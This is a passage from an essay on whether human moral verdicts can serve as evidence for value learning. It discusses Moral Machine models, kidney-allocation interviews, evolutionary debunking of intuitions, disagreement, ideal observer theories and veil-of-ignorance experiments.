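| Plus rules for six contrasts, such as humans over animals and young over old | 76.0% |
| Plus finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way interactions | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
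| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling, and it shows that about one verdict in five goes against the majority's answer to the same dilemma.

Some of the additions conflict with the idea that each character has a fixed value. People were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of children who crossed illegally with an adult. If values added up, putting the same woman on both sides of a dilemma would make no difference. When Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new experiment, three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant. The model also needed a separate rule for criminals, whom people saved over dogs less often than they did other humans.

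Accuracy in the table means agreement with people's verdicts. The model would fit equally well whether the penalty for swerving is a bias, as a utilitarian might think, or moral knowledge, as her critics might. Some patterns look more clearly like mistakes. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading towards a man instead of a woman, or a large person instead of an athlete, people treated the pedestrian almost as if he were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning. To predict verdicts more accurately, a model has to reproduce such mistakes too.

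Models that give everyone the same weights can also produce a verdict that nobody holds. Suppose half of a population calls act A worse than act B 90% of the time, and the other half does so 10% of the time. The pooled verdicts split evenly, so the model will rate the acts as equally bad. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgments about humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

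### Rules and thresholds in kidney allocation

A model may also predict verdicts well without describing how people reach them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each interviewee compared three pairs of patients, who differed in factors such as the years of life they would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and the researchers had picked them because people in an earlier study often changed their answers to them. Both pairs divided the interviewees. In one, 14 chose the first patient, and in the other, 12 did.

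Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others ranked the features, including one who considered dependents only if the patients were close on years of life gained. A few gave each patient points for favourable features, which is much closer to an additive model.

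Such rules can mislead a learner that extrapolates. Suppose a judge favours a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 73% of the time. With β = 1, a model that is linear in the number of dependents values each one at one unit and predicts that she will favour a patient with four dependents over a patient with one 95% of the time. If she cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the true figure is 50%. Ranked features cause a similar problem, because a difference in dependents can decide one comparison and have no effect on another, so no fixed weight fits both.

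Four of the interviewees changed their opinions during the conversation, some after thinking of reasons they had overlooked. The standard model would treat the earlier and later opinions as equally noisy readings of the same quantity, although the later ones may well be better.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these rules are, and people may misdescribe their own reasoning. The interviews also gave some support to the additive model. When Keswani and colleagues described five strategies, many interviewees said weighing the features was closest to what they did, though they could not give precise weights.

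*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) builds thresholds and similar rules into the choice model and reports high accuracy. Part of the evidence comes from simulated judges, each of whom made 1,000 comparisons. The researchers wrote those judges' rules, so they could check whether the model recovered them. The same check isn't possible with real people, because there is no record of the rules they use.

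### What a good fit measures

Even a perfect model of how people reach and report their views would cover only the link from view to verdict. Suppose a judge states her own view 95% of the time, and that view is true 70% of the time. Combining the two links as before, her verdict is true with probability

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68

A researcher can estimate the 95% by asking her the same questions twice. If her slips are independent, her two answers to a question agree when she states her view both times or misstates it both times:

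0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

If her two answers to the same question agree 90.5% of the time, and she states her view more often than not, the researcher can calculate that she states it 95% of the time. But the rate of agreement doesn't depend on how many of her views are true.

| Views that are true | Verdicts that are true | Repeated answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 68% | 90.5% |
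| 50% | 50% | 90.5% |
| 30% | 32% | 90.5% |

Predictive accuracy has the same limitation, because the models of Moral Machine verdicts would have scored just as well if the majority had been wrong about every dilemma.

When the judge says that an act is wrong, a learner that treats the 95% as reliability about moral truth will multiply the odds by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), when the correct multiplier is about 2.1 (0.68 ÷ 0.32). For acts that differ by one unit of badness, this amounts to using a β of 2.9 instead of 0.75.

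Repetition makes the mistake worse. Suppose the learner starts from an even prior and the judge condemns the same act three times. The learner multiplies the odds by 19 each time and ends up more than 99.9% confident that the act is wrong. The three verdicts leave little doubt about what the judge thinks, but her views are true only 70% of the time, so no number of repetitions can justify more than 70% confidence that the act is wrong.

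## What reason is there to think that moral intuitions track moral truth?

The main reasons are that people cannot form beliefs about anything without relying on how things seem to them, and that nobody has shown that moral intuition is no better than guessing. Neither reason shows how reliable moral intuition is, and critics argue that evolution would have given people many of the same intuitions whatever the moral truth was.

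A moral intuition is how a moral question seems to someone before she reasons about it. *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* (Killoren 2010) compares it to the way a twig in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. A person can have an intuition and reject it, so an intuition can be evidence for a belief without being that belief.

An intuition is evidence for a moral claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false:

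P(intuition | claim true) ÷ P(intuition | claim false) > 1

This likelihood ratio is the multiplier from the earlier examples with verdicts. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo imagines someone who would have an intuition in favor of a claim 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is nine, so having the intuition raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 90%.

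### Trusting how things seem

Michael Huemer, in *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), defends moral intuitions on the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubting it. The principle covers sight, memory and arithmetic as well as ethics. Huemer argues that people who reject it undermine their own position, because they reject it on the basis of how the matter seems to them.

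If Huemer is right, someone who finds cruelty obviously wrong doesn't have to prove that her intuitions are reliable before she trusts them. Critics object that his principle is too generous, since slavery presumably seemed permissible to many slave owners. Huemer can reply that the slave owners had grounds for doubt, but that reply depends on what counts as grounds for doubt.

The principle also doesn't supply a likelihood ratio. In Yeo's example, before the person consults her intuition, there is a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) that the claim is false and she will have the intuition anyway. Once she has the intuition, the chance that it is misleading rises to 10%. So having the intuition can't be her reason for thinking it isn't misleading, and she must already have had some reason to trust it.

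Someone who only hears about the intuition needs a further premise, because the act has not seemed wrong to him. The premise Killoren suggests is that other people's intuitions count as much as one's own unless there is a reason to discount them.

Killoren also holds intuition to a lower standard than Huemer does. Killoren imagines that Jeb and Matt both want to do the right thing, but Jeb follows his intuition while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren then asks whether there is any good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. Even a tiny advantage could matter in practice. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time has little reason to believe that the next toss will be heads, but should still bet on heads.

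He finds no good reason to think that intuition is as unreliable as a coin flip. This defends intuition against objections, but he acknowledges that he offers no positive evidence that it is more reliable. A tiny advantage over a coin flip would also be of little use for learning moral truths. If intuitions were 50.1% reliable, each would have a likelihood ratio of 1.004, and about 550 independent intuitions would have to agree to raise a probability from 50% to 90%.

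### Comparisons with perception and mathematics

Other defenders compare moral intuition with abilities that people already trust. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, notes that Robert Audi compares it with perception, and Huemer with intuition about mathematics. The comparison gives a positive reason to trust moral intuition if the same mental process produces both kinds of belief, because the process's record on questions with known answers would then be evidence about its record on moral questions.

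Sinhababu defends this kind of inference with the example of Galileo's telescope. Astronomers trusted what it showed of Jupiter's moons, though a sceptic could have said that its accuracy about ships and lighthouses showed nothing about its accuracy about the moons. In 1676 Ole Rømer used an eclipse of one of those moons to estimate the speed of light to within 30%. The inference worked because the telescope's optics are the same whatever it points at.

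It is less clear that moral and mathematical intuition work the same way. Mathematicians can also test an intuition by looking for a proof, and someone who thinks she sees a cup can reach for it. If moral intuition were much less reliable than mathematical intuition, we would have no comparable way to find out.

The same method can also count against moral intuitions. People judge large numbers badly, and often place a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a line. In one experiment that Sinhababu describes, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 seabirds from an oil spill. The typical offers were $80, $78 and $88. If a poor sense of number explains both results, intuitions about very large harms deserve little trust. But the offers may partly reflect what people consider a normal donation, rather than how bad they think the deaths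 would be.

### Checking intuitions against one another

People can also test an intuition by checking whether it fits their other moral beliefs, but those beliefs rest on intuitions too. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) compares this to cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If most of a person's original moral beliefs are false, making them consistent with one another won't bring her closer to the truth.

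Consistency is a weak test because false beliefs can pass it. If someone ranks a hundred acts from least bad to worst, the reverse ranking is just as consistent. Killoren imagines a slave owner who thinks it would be wrong to enslave his own mother but permissible to enslave another woman, and who cannot name a relevant difference. Killoren argues that even he isn't inconsistent, because he can fail to find a relevant difference without believing that there is none.

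If one process leads some people to think that genocide is permissible and others to think that it is not, it has produced at least one false belief. Sinhababu points out that we can know this without knowing which belief is false. Comparing intuitions can therefore show that a process is unreliable, but not that it is reliable.

Checking perception is circular in a similar way, since people check their eyes with their hands and with other people's eyes, and few conclude that they should distrust their senses. But a perceptual belief often leads to predictions that could fail, as when a traveller walks towards a mirage and finds no water. When a moral belief clashes with a new intuition, the check is only another intuition. The circularity is no reason to think that moral intuitions are false, but it means that nobody has measured how often they are true.

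### Street's evolutionary argument

Street offers a positive reason for doubt. Her target is realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had a huge influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say how that influence is related to the independent truths about value.
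3. If they are unrelated, most of our evaluative judgments are probably false, because only an extraordinary coincidence would have made them true.
4. If they are related because it helped our ancestors to grasp those truths, realists are offering a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one.
5. Realists must therefore accept either an implausible scepticism or a poor scientific explanation.

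In support of step 1, Street notes that people in many cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Both attitudes would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Chimpanzees also seem somewhat inclined to help those who have helped them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for. Street accepts that culture and reflection shape people's judgments too, but thinks that both start from tendencies that selection produced.

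For step 3, she compares relying on selection to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

The better hypothesis in step 4 is that evaluative judgments were useful because of what they led people to do. Just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the judgment that one should return favours leads people to return them. The judgment would have helped them reproduce whether or not it was true. Street argues that this hypothesis is simpler and clearer than the realist's, and explains more about why people make the judgments they do.

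She concludes that realism is false, not that people know nothing about value. If truths about value depend on people's attitudes, selection helped shape both the truths and the judgments, which would explain why they often match.

Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and several philosophers have challenged them. Artiga (2015) defends the hypothesis Street rejects in step 4, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether morality evolved in the way Street and another critic, Richard Joyce, suppose. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* argues that current evidence cannot settle whether moral beliefs have the kind of origin that would undermine them, and that this uncertainty may itself be a reason for scepticism.

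### The argument in terms of likelihoods

Suppose a mother feels that she owes more to her own child than to a stranger's. If natural selection would have given her this feeling with 90% probability whether or not it was correct, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so the feeling is no evidence about what she owes.

Yeo regards a ratio of one as a special case and distinguishes two weaker kinds of debunking. The first shows that people could easily have lacked the intuition even if the claim is true, as when intuitions vary with culture or with the wording of a case. The second shows that people might well have had the intuition even if the claim were false. The table starts from a prior of 50% and adds the case where both kinds apply.

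| What the observer learns | P(intuition, if true) | P(intuition, if false) | Ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| People could easily have lacked the intuition | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| People might well have had it anyway | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Raising the false-positive rate by 40 points therefore weakens the evidence more than lowering the true-positive rate by 40 points. Yeo proves that this holds for any two changes of equal size, as long as the intuition was evidence for the claim to begin with. Showing that people could easily have lacked the intuition may not weaken the evidence at all. If history might have left them with no intuition on the subject, both rates could fall by half, to 45% and 5%, and their ratio would still be nine.

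Yeo concludes only that people who had trusted their intuitions too much should become less confident in them by some amount. Someone who had already allowed for the influence of evolution does not need to lower their confidence.

An evolutionary explanation of an intuition can matter even if it is unproven. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that selection would have produced the intuition 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, and a 50% chance that the figures in the first row are right. The chance of having the intuition if the claim is false is then 50%, the average of 90% and 10%, so her confidence in the claim should be 64% rather than 90%.

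### What "if the claim were false" means

If basic moral truths are necessary, the earlier puzzle about reliability returns, because P(intuition | claim false) seems to describe an impossible situation. On the usual theory, any claim about what would have happened if something impossible had been the case is trivially true. It would then be true both that people would have had the same intuitions if cruelty had been permissible and that they would have had different ones.

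Yeo avoids the problem by treating the likelihoods as epistemic probabilities, which describe how confident someone should be given what she knows. Consider whether 1,007 is prime. The answer could not have been different, but a student who hasn't worked it out can still ask how likely her friend is to say "prime" if it is prime, and how likely if it isn't. If her friend is right about nine in ten numbers of that size, whether or not they are prime, the answers are 90% and 10%. (It isn't prime, because 19 × 53 = 1,007.)

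Arithmetic is a harder case for this approach than ethics. Standard probability theory requires complete certainty about logical truths, and many philosophers think arithmetic follows from logic and definitions. But moral truths could be necessary without being truths of logic. On a widely held view, for example, water is necessarily H₂O, yet chemists once had good reason to be unsure that water was H₂O.

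This defines the likelihoods but doesn't supply the numbers. The student's numbers came from her friend's record on questions that other people had checked. Ethics has no such record, so an observer's numbers depend partly on what she already believes about morality. Two observers who agree about evolution could therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio.

### Replies that rely on moral premises

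Some philosophers reply that a third factor explains why moral beliefs tend to match moral truths, even if neither causes the other. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low pressure causes both. Yeo describes two versions of this reply. David Enoch argues that selection tends to produce beliefs that promote survival, and that survival tends to be good, so beliefs that selection favours will often be true. Erik Wielenberg argues that any creature able to form beliefs about rights must have a sophisticated mind, and that a creature with such a mind has rights.

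The obvious objection is that selection would have produced the belief that survival is good anyway. Suppose an observer is 60% confident that survival is good. She thinks a moral belief favoured by selection has a 90% chance of being true if survival is good and a 50% chance if it isn't. She should then be 74% confident in such a belief (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). The increase from 50% comes entirely from her 60% confidence that survival is good. If selection would have made survival seem good to her either way, the fact that it seems good cannot justify that 60%. A third factor can therefore let confidence in one moral belief support others, but the first belief needs independent support.

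Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, he argues, selection has pushed people towards many true beliefs. If not, people are badly mistaken, and realists should admit it. He concludes that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. But a realist who wants to know how far to trust her intuitions still has to decide how likely each case is.

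In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Katia Vavova argues that nobody can show that evolution led people away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth is. She is responding to the worry that we have no reason to expect evolution to track truths that are independent of our attitudes. A critic who assumes nothing about morality, she replies, cannot rule out that the judgments that helped our ancestors survive are exactly the true ones. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, she turns this into a dilemma. Either people have no reason to think that their moral beliefs are mistaken, or they know enough about morality to correct the mistakes.

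This is a good reply to a critic who claims to have shown that most moral beliefs are false, but it is less effective against one who claims only that intuitions are uninformative. An observer with no views about morality would have no reason to expect adaptive judgments to be true more often than false, or therefore to set the likelihood ratio above one. Vavova could fairly answer that the same standard would undermine perception, because someone who set aside all her beliefs about the physical world could not show that her eyes were reliable either. The disagreement is therefore about whether people may use some moral beliefs to judge how reliable moral intuition is.

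### Debunking only some intuitions

Some critics try to discredit particular intuitions and keep the rest. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others, but permissible to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Joshua Greene's brain-imaging research suggests that people respond differently because pushing someone arouses stronger emotions. Peter Singer takes this as a reason to doubt that anything justifies judging the two cases differently.

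Killoren replies that an intuition caused by emotion can still be informative. An emotion can indicate that an act is wrong without making it wrong, just as a thermometer indicates that a room is warm without making it warm. The fact that some emotions are clearly poor guides to morality doesn't defeat this reply. Many people feel disgust when they watch open-heart surgery, but it doesn't seem wrong to them, so the feeling behind their intuition about the bridge may be of a different kind.

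Sinhababu suggests sorting intuitions by the process that produces them. He proposes that psychologists test the hypothesis that people learn that pleasure is good by attending to their own experience, a generally reliable process, while all their other basic moral beliefs come from emotions that lead different people to contradictory conclusions. If they confirmed it, the evidence would favour hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

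The intuition that pain is bad is vulnerable to the evolutionary argument. Creatures that didn't mind pain would have left few descendants, so selection would probably have made pain seem bad whether or not it was. Street argues specifically against a realist account of why pain is bad. Someone who debunks only some intuitions has to show that the same argument doesn't also undermine the ones she keeps.

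### What disagreement shows

Disagreement limits how reliable people can be on average, and we can work out the limit without knowing who is right. Suppose 60% of people think a doctor acted wrongly when he lied to a patient, and 40% think he didn't. If the question has one right answer, at most 60% of them are right.

| Split of opinion | Share who are right, if the majority is right | Share who are right, if the minority is right |
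|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 40% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 0% |

If people split 60/40 on every question in a set, and the majority is right on three-quarters of them, average accuracy is 55% (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4), and it cannot exceed 60% however often the majority is right. Some people could still be far more accurate than the average, but we can't tell who they are from the split.

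The calculation applies to moral intuition only if people are answering the same moral question and agree about the nonmoral facts. Two people who share a moral theory may disagree about whether a treatment is obligatory because they disagree about whether it is safe. Sinhababu thinks that many disagreements are not only about nonmoral facts, and that some factual errors are excuses for moral ones, as when people convince themselves that a group they want to mistreat is less intelligent.

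The amount of disagreement an observer finds also depends on which questions they choose. Killoren discusses an example from Sarah McGrath, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion but agree about countless other things, including that slavery is abhorrent and that hurting people for fun is wrong. Looking only at controversial questions would therefore make moral intuition seem less reliable than it is across all moral questions. But Ann and Beth's shared beliefs give Ann a reason to think that Beth is about as good a judge as she is herself. If each is 80% reliable and they judge independently, one verdict multiplies the odds that abortion is wrong by four and the other multiplies them by a quarter, so together they leave the probability unchanged.

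Disturbingly, this seems to imply that we should doubt that slavery is wrong if most people who ever lived found it permissible and were as good at judging such questions as we are. Killoren questions whether most people did find it permissible, but his main reply is that a person can sometimes discount other people's intuitions because of how she came to encounter them.

Killoren imagines two isolated tribes. In one, a disease has killed everyone who found slavery permissible, and in the other, a disease has killed everyone who found it wrong. Lisa, who is from the first tribe and thinks slavery is wrong, visits the second. Everyone there would accept slavery even if nearly all of the tribe had opposed it before the disease, so she learns almost nothing from their agreement. Killoren argues that she can still trust her own intuition, because the disease in her tribe affected whether she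 survived but didn't make her intuition any less reliable. He thinks biological and cultural evolution may have had similar effects on real societies.

By the same reasoning, a member of the second tribe could dismiss Lisa's intuition and trust his own. Killoren accepts that the two could then rationally disagree even after sharing everything they know. An outside observer trying to learn from both tribes can't use this reasoning, because neither intuition is her own. She knows that the survivors in each tribe would hold the same views whether slavery was wrong or not, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of one.

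## Could an ideal observer's judgments stand in for the missing truth?

They could, for anyone who accepts that an act is wrong if a suitably improved judge would disapprove of it. On that view, the improved judge's verdict is the standard for an ordinary one, and researchers can sometimes measure part of the difference between them. But someone has to decide which changes to a judge are improvements, and improved judges may still disagree.

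### Firth's ideal observer

Adam Smith and David Hume defended early versions of this idea, and Roderick Firth developed its best-known modern form in 1952. He set six conditions for an ideal observer and proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. No such observer has to exist, just as salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water.

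| Condition | What the observer is like | Error it removes | How to vary it in real judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | Ignorance | Tell them more about the case |
| Omnipercipient | Imagines all those facts vividly and at once | Weak imagination | Let them meet the people affected |
| Disinterested | Has no stake in what happens to any particular person | Partiality | Hide which role they will have |
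| Dispassionate | Feels no jealousy, hatred or other emotion towards particular people | Heat | Ask again once they are calm |
| Consistent | Always reacts to the same act in the same way | Inconsistency | Show them their earlier answers |
| Normal | Resembles an ordinary person in other respects | Unclear | Unclear |

Firth leaves moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because the definition would otherwise be circular. If the observer already knew which acts were wrong, its judgments could hardly be what makes them wrong. The last condition is the vaguest, but the theory needs something like it because a being could meet the other five and feel nothing about cruelty.

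### What this does for the likelihood

If the moral fact is the ideal observer's verdict, the likelihood becomes P(actual verdict | idealised verdict). A researcher can't observe the idealised verdict, but she can improve ordinary judges in one respect and see whether their verdicts change. For example, she could ask 200 people whether a doctor was wrong to lie to his patient, tell them that the patient had asked for the truth, and ask again.

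| | Later says "wrong" | Later says "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| First said "wrong" | 70 | 20 |
| First said "not wrong" | 30 | 80 |

Of the 100 people whose informed verdict is "wrong", 70 had said "wrong" at first, compared with 20 of the other 100. An uninformed verdict of "wrong" therefore multiplies the odds that the informed verdict is "wrong" by 3.5. This likelihood ratio is measured, which seemed impossible without an answer key for moral verdicts.

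The informed judges still fall short of the ideal, because they may be partial or upset. If the ideal verdict bears on the first verdict only through the informed one, then

P(actual | ideal) = Σ P(actual | informed) × P(informed | ideal)

and the experiment supplies only the first factor.

| How often informed verdicts match the ideal | Says "wrong" if the ideal verdict is "wrong" | Says "wrong" if it is not | Multiplier |
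|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 1 |

### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), worked with real people instead. His competent judge has at least normal intelligence, and knows what an average intelligent person knows as well as the facts of the case. She is also reasonable, meaning she follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were her own.

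Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls counts only her considered judgments, which meet seven conditions:

- She will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other.
- She does not stand to gain personally.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind.
- She has looked into the facts carefully, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
- She feels certain.
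- Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases, at different times and places.
- She did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls wanted to find principles that would reproduce these judgments case by case, and he presumed that such principles would at least come close to reasonable ones. So he treats competent judges as likely to be right, whereas for Firth the ideal observer's reaction settles what is right. A value learner could use Rawls's conditions to choose its data without defining moral truth. But it would lose a lot of data, including every Moral Machine verdict, because Rawls excludes hypothetical cases.

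The requirement of agreement discards the cases that divide competent judges, so the judges will agree about the remaining cases however unreliable they are. The ban on applying principles prevents a similar problem. If a utilitarian worked out her verdicts by adding up welfare, they would fit utilitarianism perfectly even if utilitarianism were false.

### Full information and full rationality

Later philosophers mostly replaced the detached spectator with an improved version of the person herself, and many began with what is good for her rather than what is morally wrong. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. A man who craves a cigarette might lose the craving this way.

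Peter Railton (1986) noticed that what a person would want if she were fully informed may not suit her as she is. If she knew everything, for example, she would have no use for a guidebook, though she may need one now. He therefore asked what her fully informed self would want her to want in her actual, ignorant position. For moral questions, he used a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally.

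David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible. Michael Smith (1994) identified what a person has reason to do with what her fully rational self would want her to do, where full rationality requires true beliefs and coherent desires. He also claimed that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about any given situation.

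A person's actual verdicts are better evidence about an improved version of herself than about a detached spectator. But if the ideal judge is an improved version of the person, there may be a different one for everyone.

### Experiments behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls later proposed a thought experiment that removes partiality. People choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Psychologists have turned this into an exercise for real people making moral judgments.

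Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. One used the case in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five people. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six and said what they would selfishly want. They would have a five in six chance of living if the man was pushed and a one in six chance if he wasn't. These participants were then more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary case than people who had skipped the exercise. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a real choice between two charities and a question about self-driving cars.

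The shift might have come from thinking about probabilities rather than from impartiality. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave 735 people a case in which a car must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, which treats all ten people equally, and the other imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both exercises involved the same arithmetic, but the first group approved more of sacrificing the passenger. This is good evidence that thinking about probabilities alone didn't cause the shift. It doesn't show how much impartiality contributed, because imagining that they were probably the passenger may have made the second group less willing to sacrifice the passenger.

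Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked about a case in which young and old have opposing interests. A doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, a 25-year-old arrived moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In two studies, of 414 and 1,276 people, older participants tended to oppose saving the younger patient, but those who had first imagined a 50% chance of being either patient tended to favour it. We would expect this shift among older people if partiality had been distorting the ordinary verdicts.

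Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked people to choose a principle instead of judging a case. Their 2,508 participants played a game in which four players harvest trees, some from much poorer positions than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the worst-off players or collecting as many trees as possible. In practice, the second principle helped players who were already well placed. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

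| Study | Participants | Version | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | × 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | × 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Played in real time | × 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | × 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise a share of 30% to 53%. The much larger figure from the first study is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The labels in the last study no longer mentioned disadvantaged players, so some of the effect in the other studies may depend on that wording, though a sample of 235 people could easily be too small to detect a modest effect.

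Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that the dilemma experiments support consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Even if that is right, the dilemmas provide little evidence about which outcomes are best. In the bridge case, someone dies either way, so a person who cared most about the worst-off would have no reason to prefer that five die. In the ventilator case, the worst fate is presumably dying at 25, so concern for the worst-off and maximising years of life both favour the younger patient. In the tree game, helping the worst-off conflicted with maximising the total, and the veil moved people away from the larger total.

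Less selfish judges may also disagree more. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) had participants divide money with someone else. He asked some of them what they found morally right before they knew whether they would divide the money or receive it. Those who then divided it were 92% more willing to give up money for their ideals than dividers he had not asked, but their choices were also 33% more polarised. In their stated opinions, 47% of dividers favoured the largest total, 18% favoured the worse-off player, 18% favoured equality and 14% thought it right to be selfish.

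Kurschilgen explains this by treating a choice as a weighted average of what pays best, what other people do and what the person thinks right. For example, two dividers might think it right to give 20 and 80, while giving nothing pays best for both. If self-interest and morality have equal weight, and what other people do has none, they give 10 and 40. If morality's weight rises to 75%, they give 15 and 60. The gap grows from 30 to 45 because their shared self-interest now hides less of their disagreement. But the experiment introduced the moral question and the veil together, so the question alone may have caused the effect.

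### When does a shift reveal an error?

These experiments show that people judge differently under different conditions. People also judge differently after several drinks, and nobody infers that their sober verdicts were mistaken. A shift is evidence that the original verdicts were wrong only to someone who already accepts that the new condition improves judgment.

Few would deny this about learning a true and relevant fact. The veil is more controversial. Someone who believes that it is wrong to use a person as a mere means can agree that partiality distorts judgment and still object to the exercise with the bridge. The exercise asks what a selfish person would want if she had an equal chance of being each of the six, and such a person would hardly care whether the one who dies is a bystander or is used as a means. The objector would therefore say that the exercise introduces an error instead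 of removing one.

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether participants stood by what they had chosen behind the veil. After the game, they gave everyone a new position and let them choose again. The most informative participants were those whose rule had helped them before but would now exclude them. Among those in the second study who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of the veil group kept the rule, against 30% of those who had known their position. This may show that people endorse impartial choices on reflection. But the participants in this comparison who had known their position had all chosen a rule that they knew would help them, so many may have dropped it because it no longer did. Among people who had chosen the largest total, the veil made little difference (29% against 33%).

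Another problem is that most of these comparisons are between different people, so they show the net shift in verdicts but not how many people would change their verdict in each direction. Suppose 40% of one group approve of an act, and 60% of another group approve of it behind the veil. Perhaps the veil would change only 20% of people's verdicts, all towards approval. Or it might change everyone's, with 60% moving to approval and 40% moving away from it. An ordinary verdict of approval would guarantee approval behind the veil in the first case and rule it out in the second. Asking the same people twice would show how their verdicts change, except that some would repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

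### Could one mind take in all the relevant lives?

David Sobel (1994) doubted that full information is possible for a single judge. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. Part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing what other lives are available, and a judge who knows every other life can't experience that. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each before starting the next and recovers all the memories at once at the end, it is unclear why her reaction to them should count as a good judgment.

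Connie Rosati (1995) added that people's personalities affect how they appreciate experiences. A shy woman may have to become less shy to grasp what a life of performing offers. But the more the idealisation changes her, the less reason she has to accept what the resulting person wants for her.

These objections are serious for a theory on which the ideal judge must rank whole lives, but they matter less for the doctor's lie, where the relevant experiences are mainly those of a doctor, a patient and perhaps a family. A defender can also drop the requirement that the judge be omniscient and ask whether verdicts stabilise as judges learn more. If people stop changing their minds after the tenth relevant fact, we may not need to know what they would think after the millionth. But if they keep changing their minds, there may be no idealised verdict for the likelihood to refer to.

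### Why idealise without an independent truth?

David Enoch (2005) asked why anyone who thinks that our responses make things valuable should idealise those responses. It makes sense to want calm, informed judges if they are trying to discover an independent moral truth, just as we keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if judges' reactions create the moral truth, Enoch sees no obvious reason to prefer calm, informed ones.

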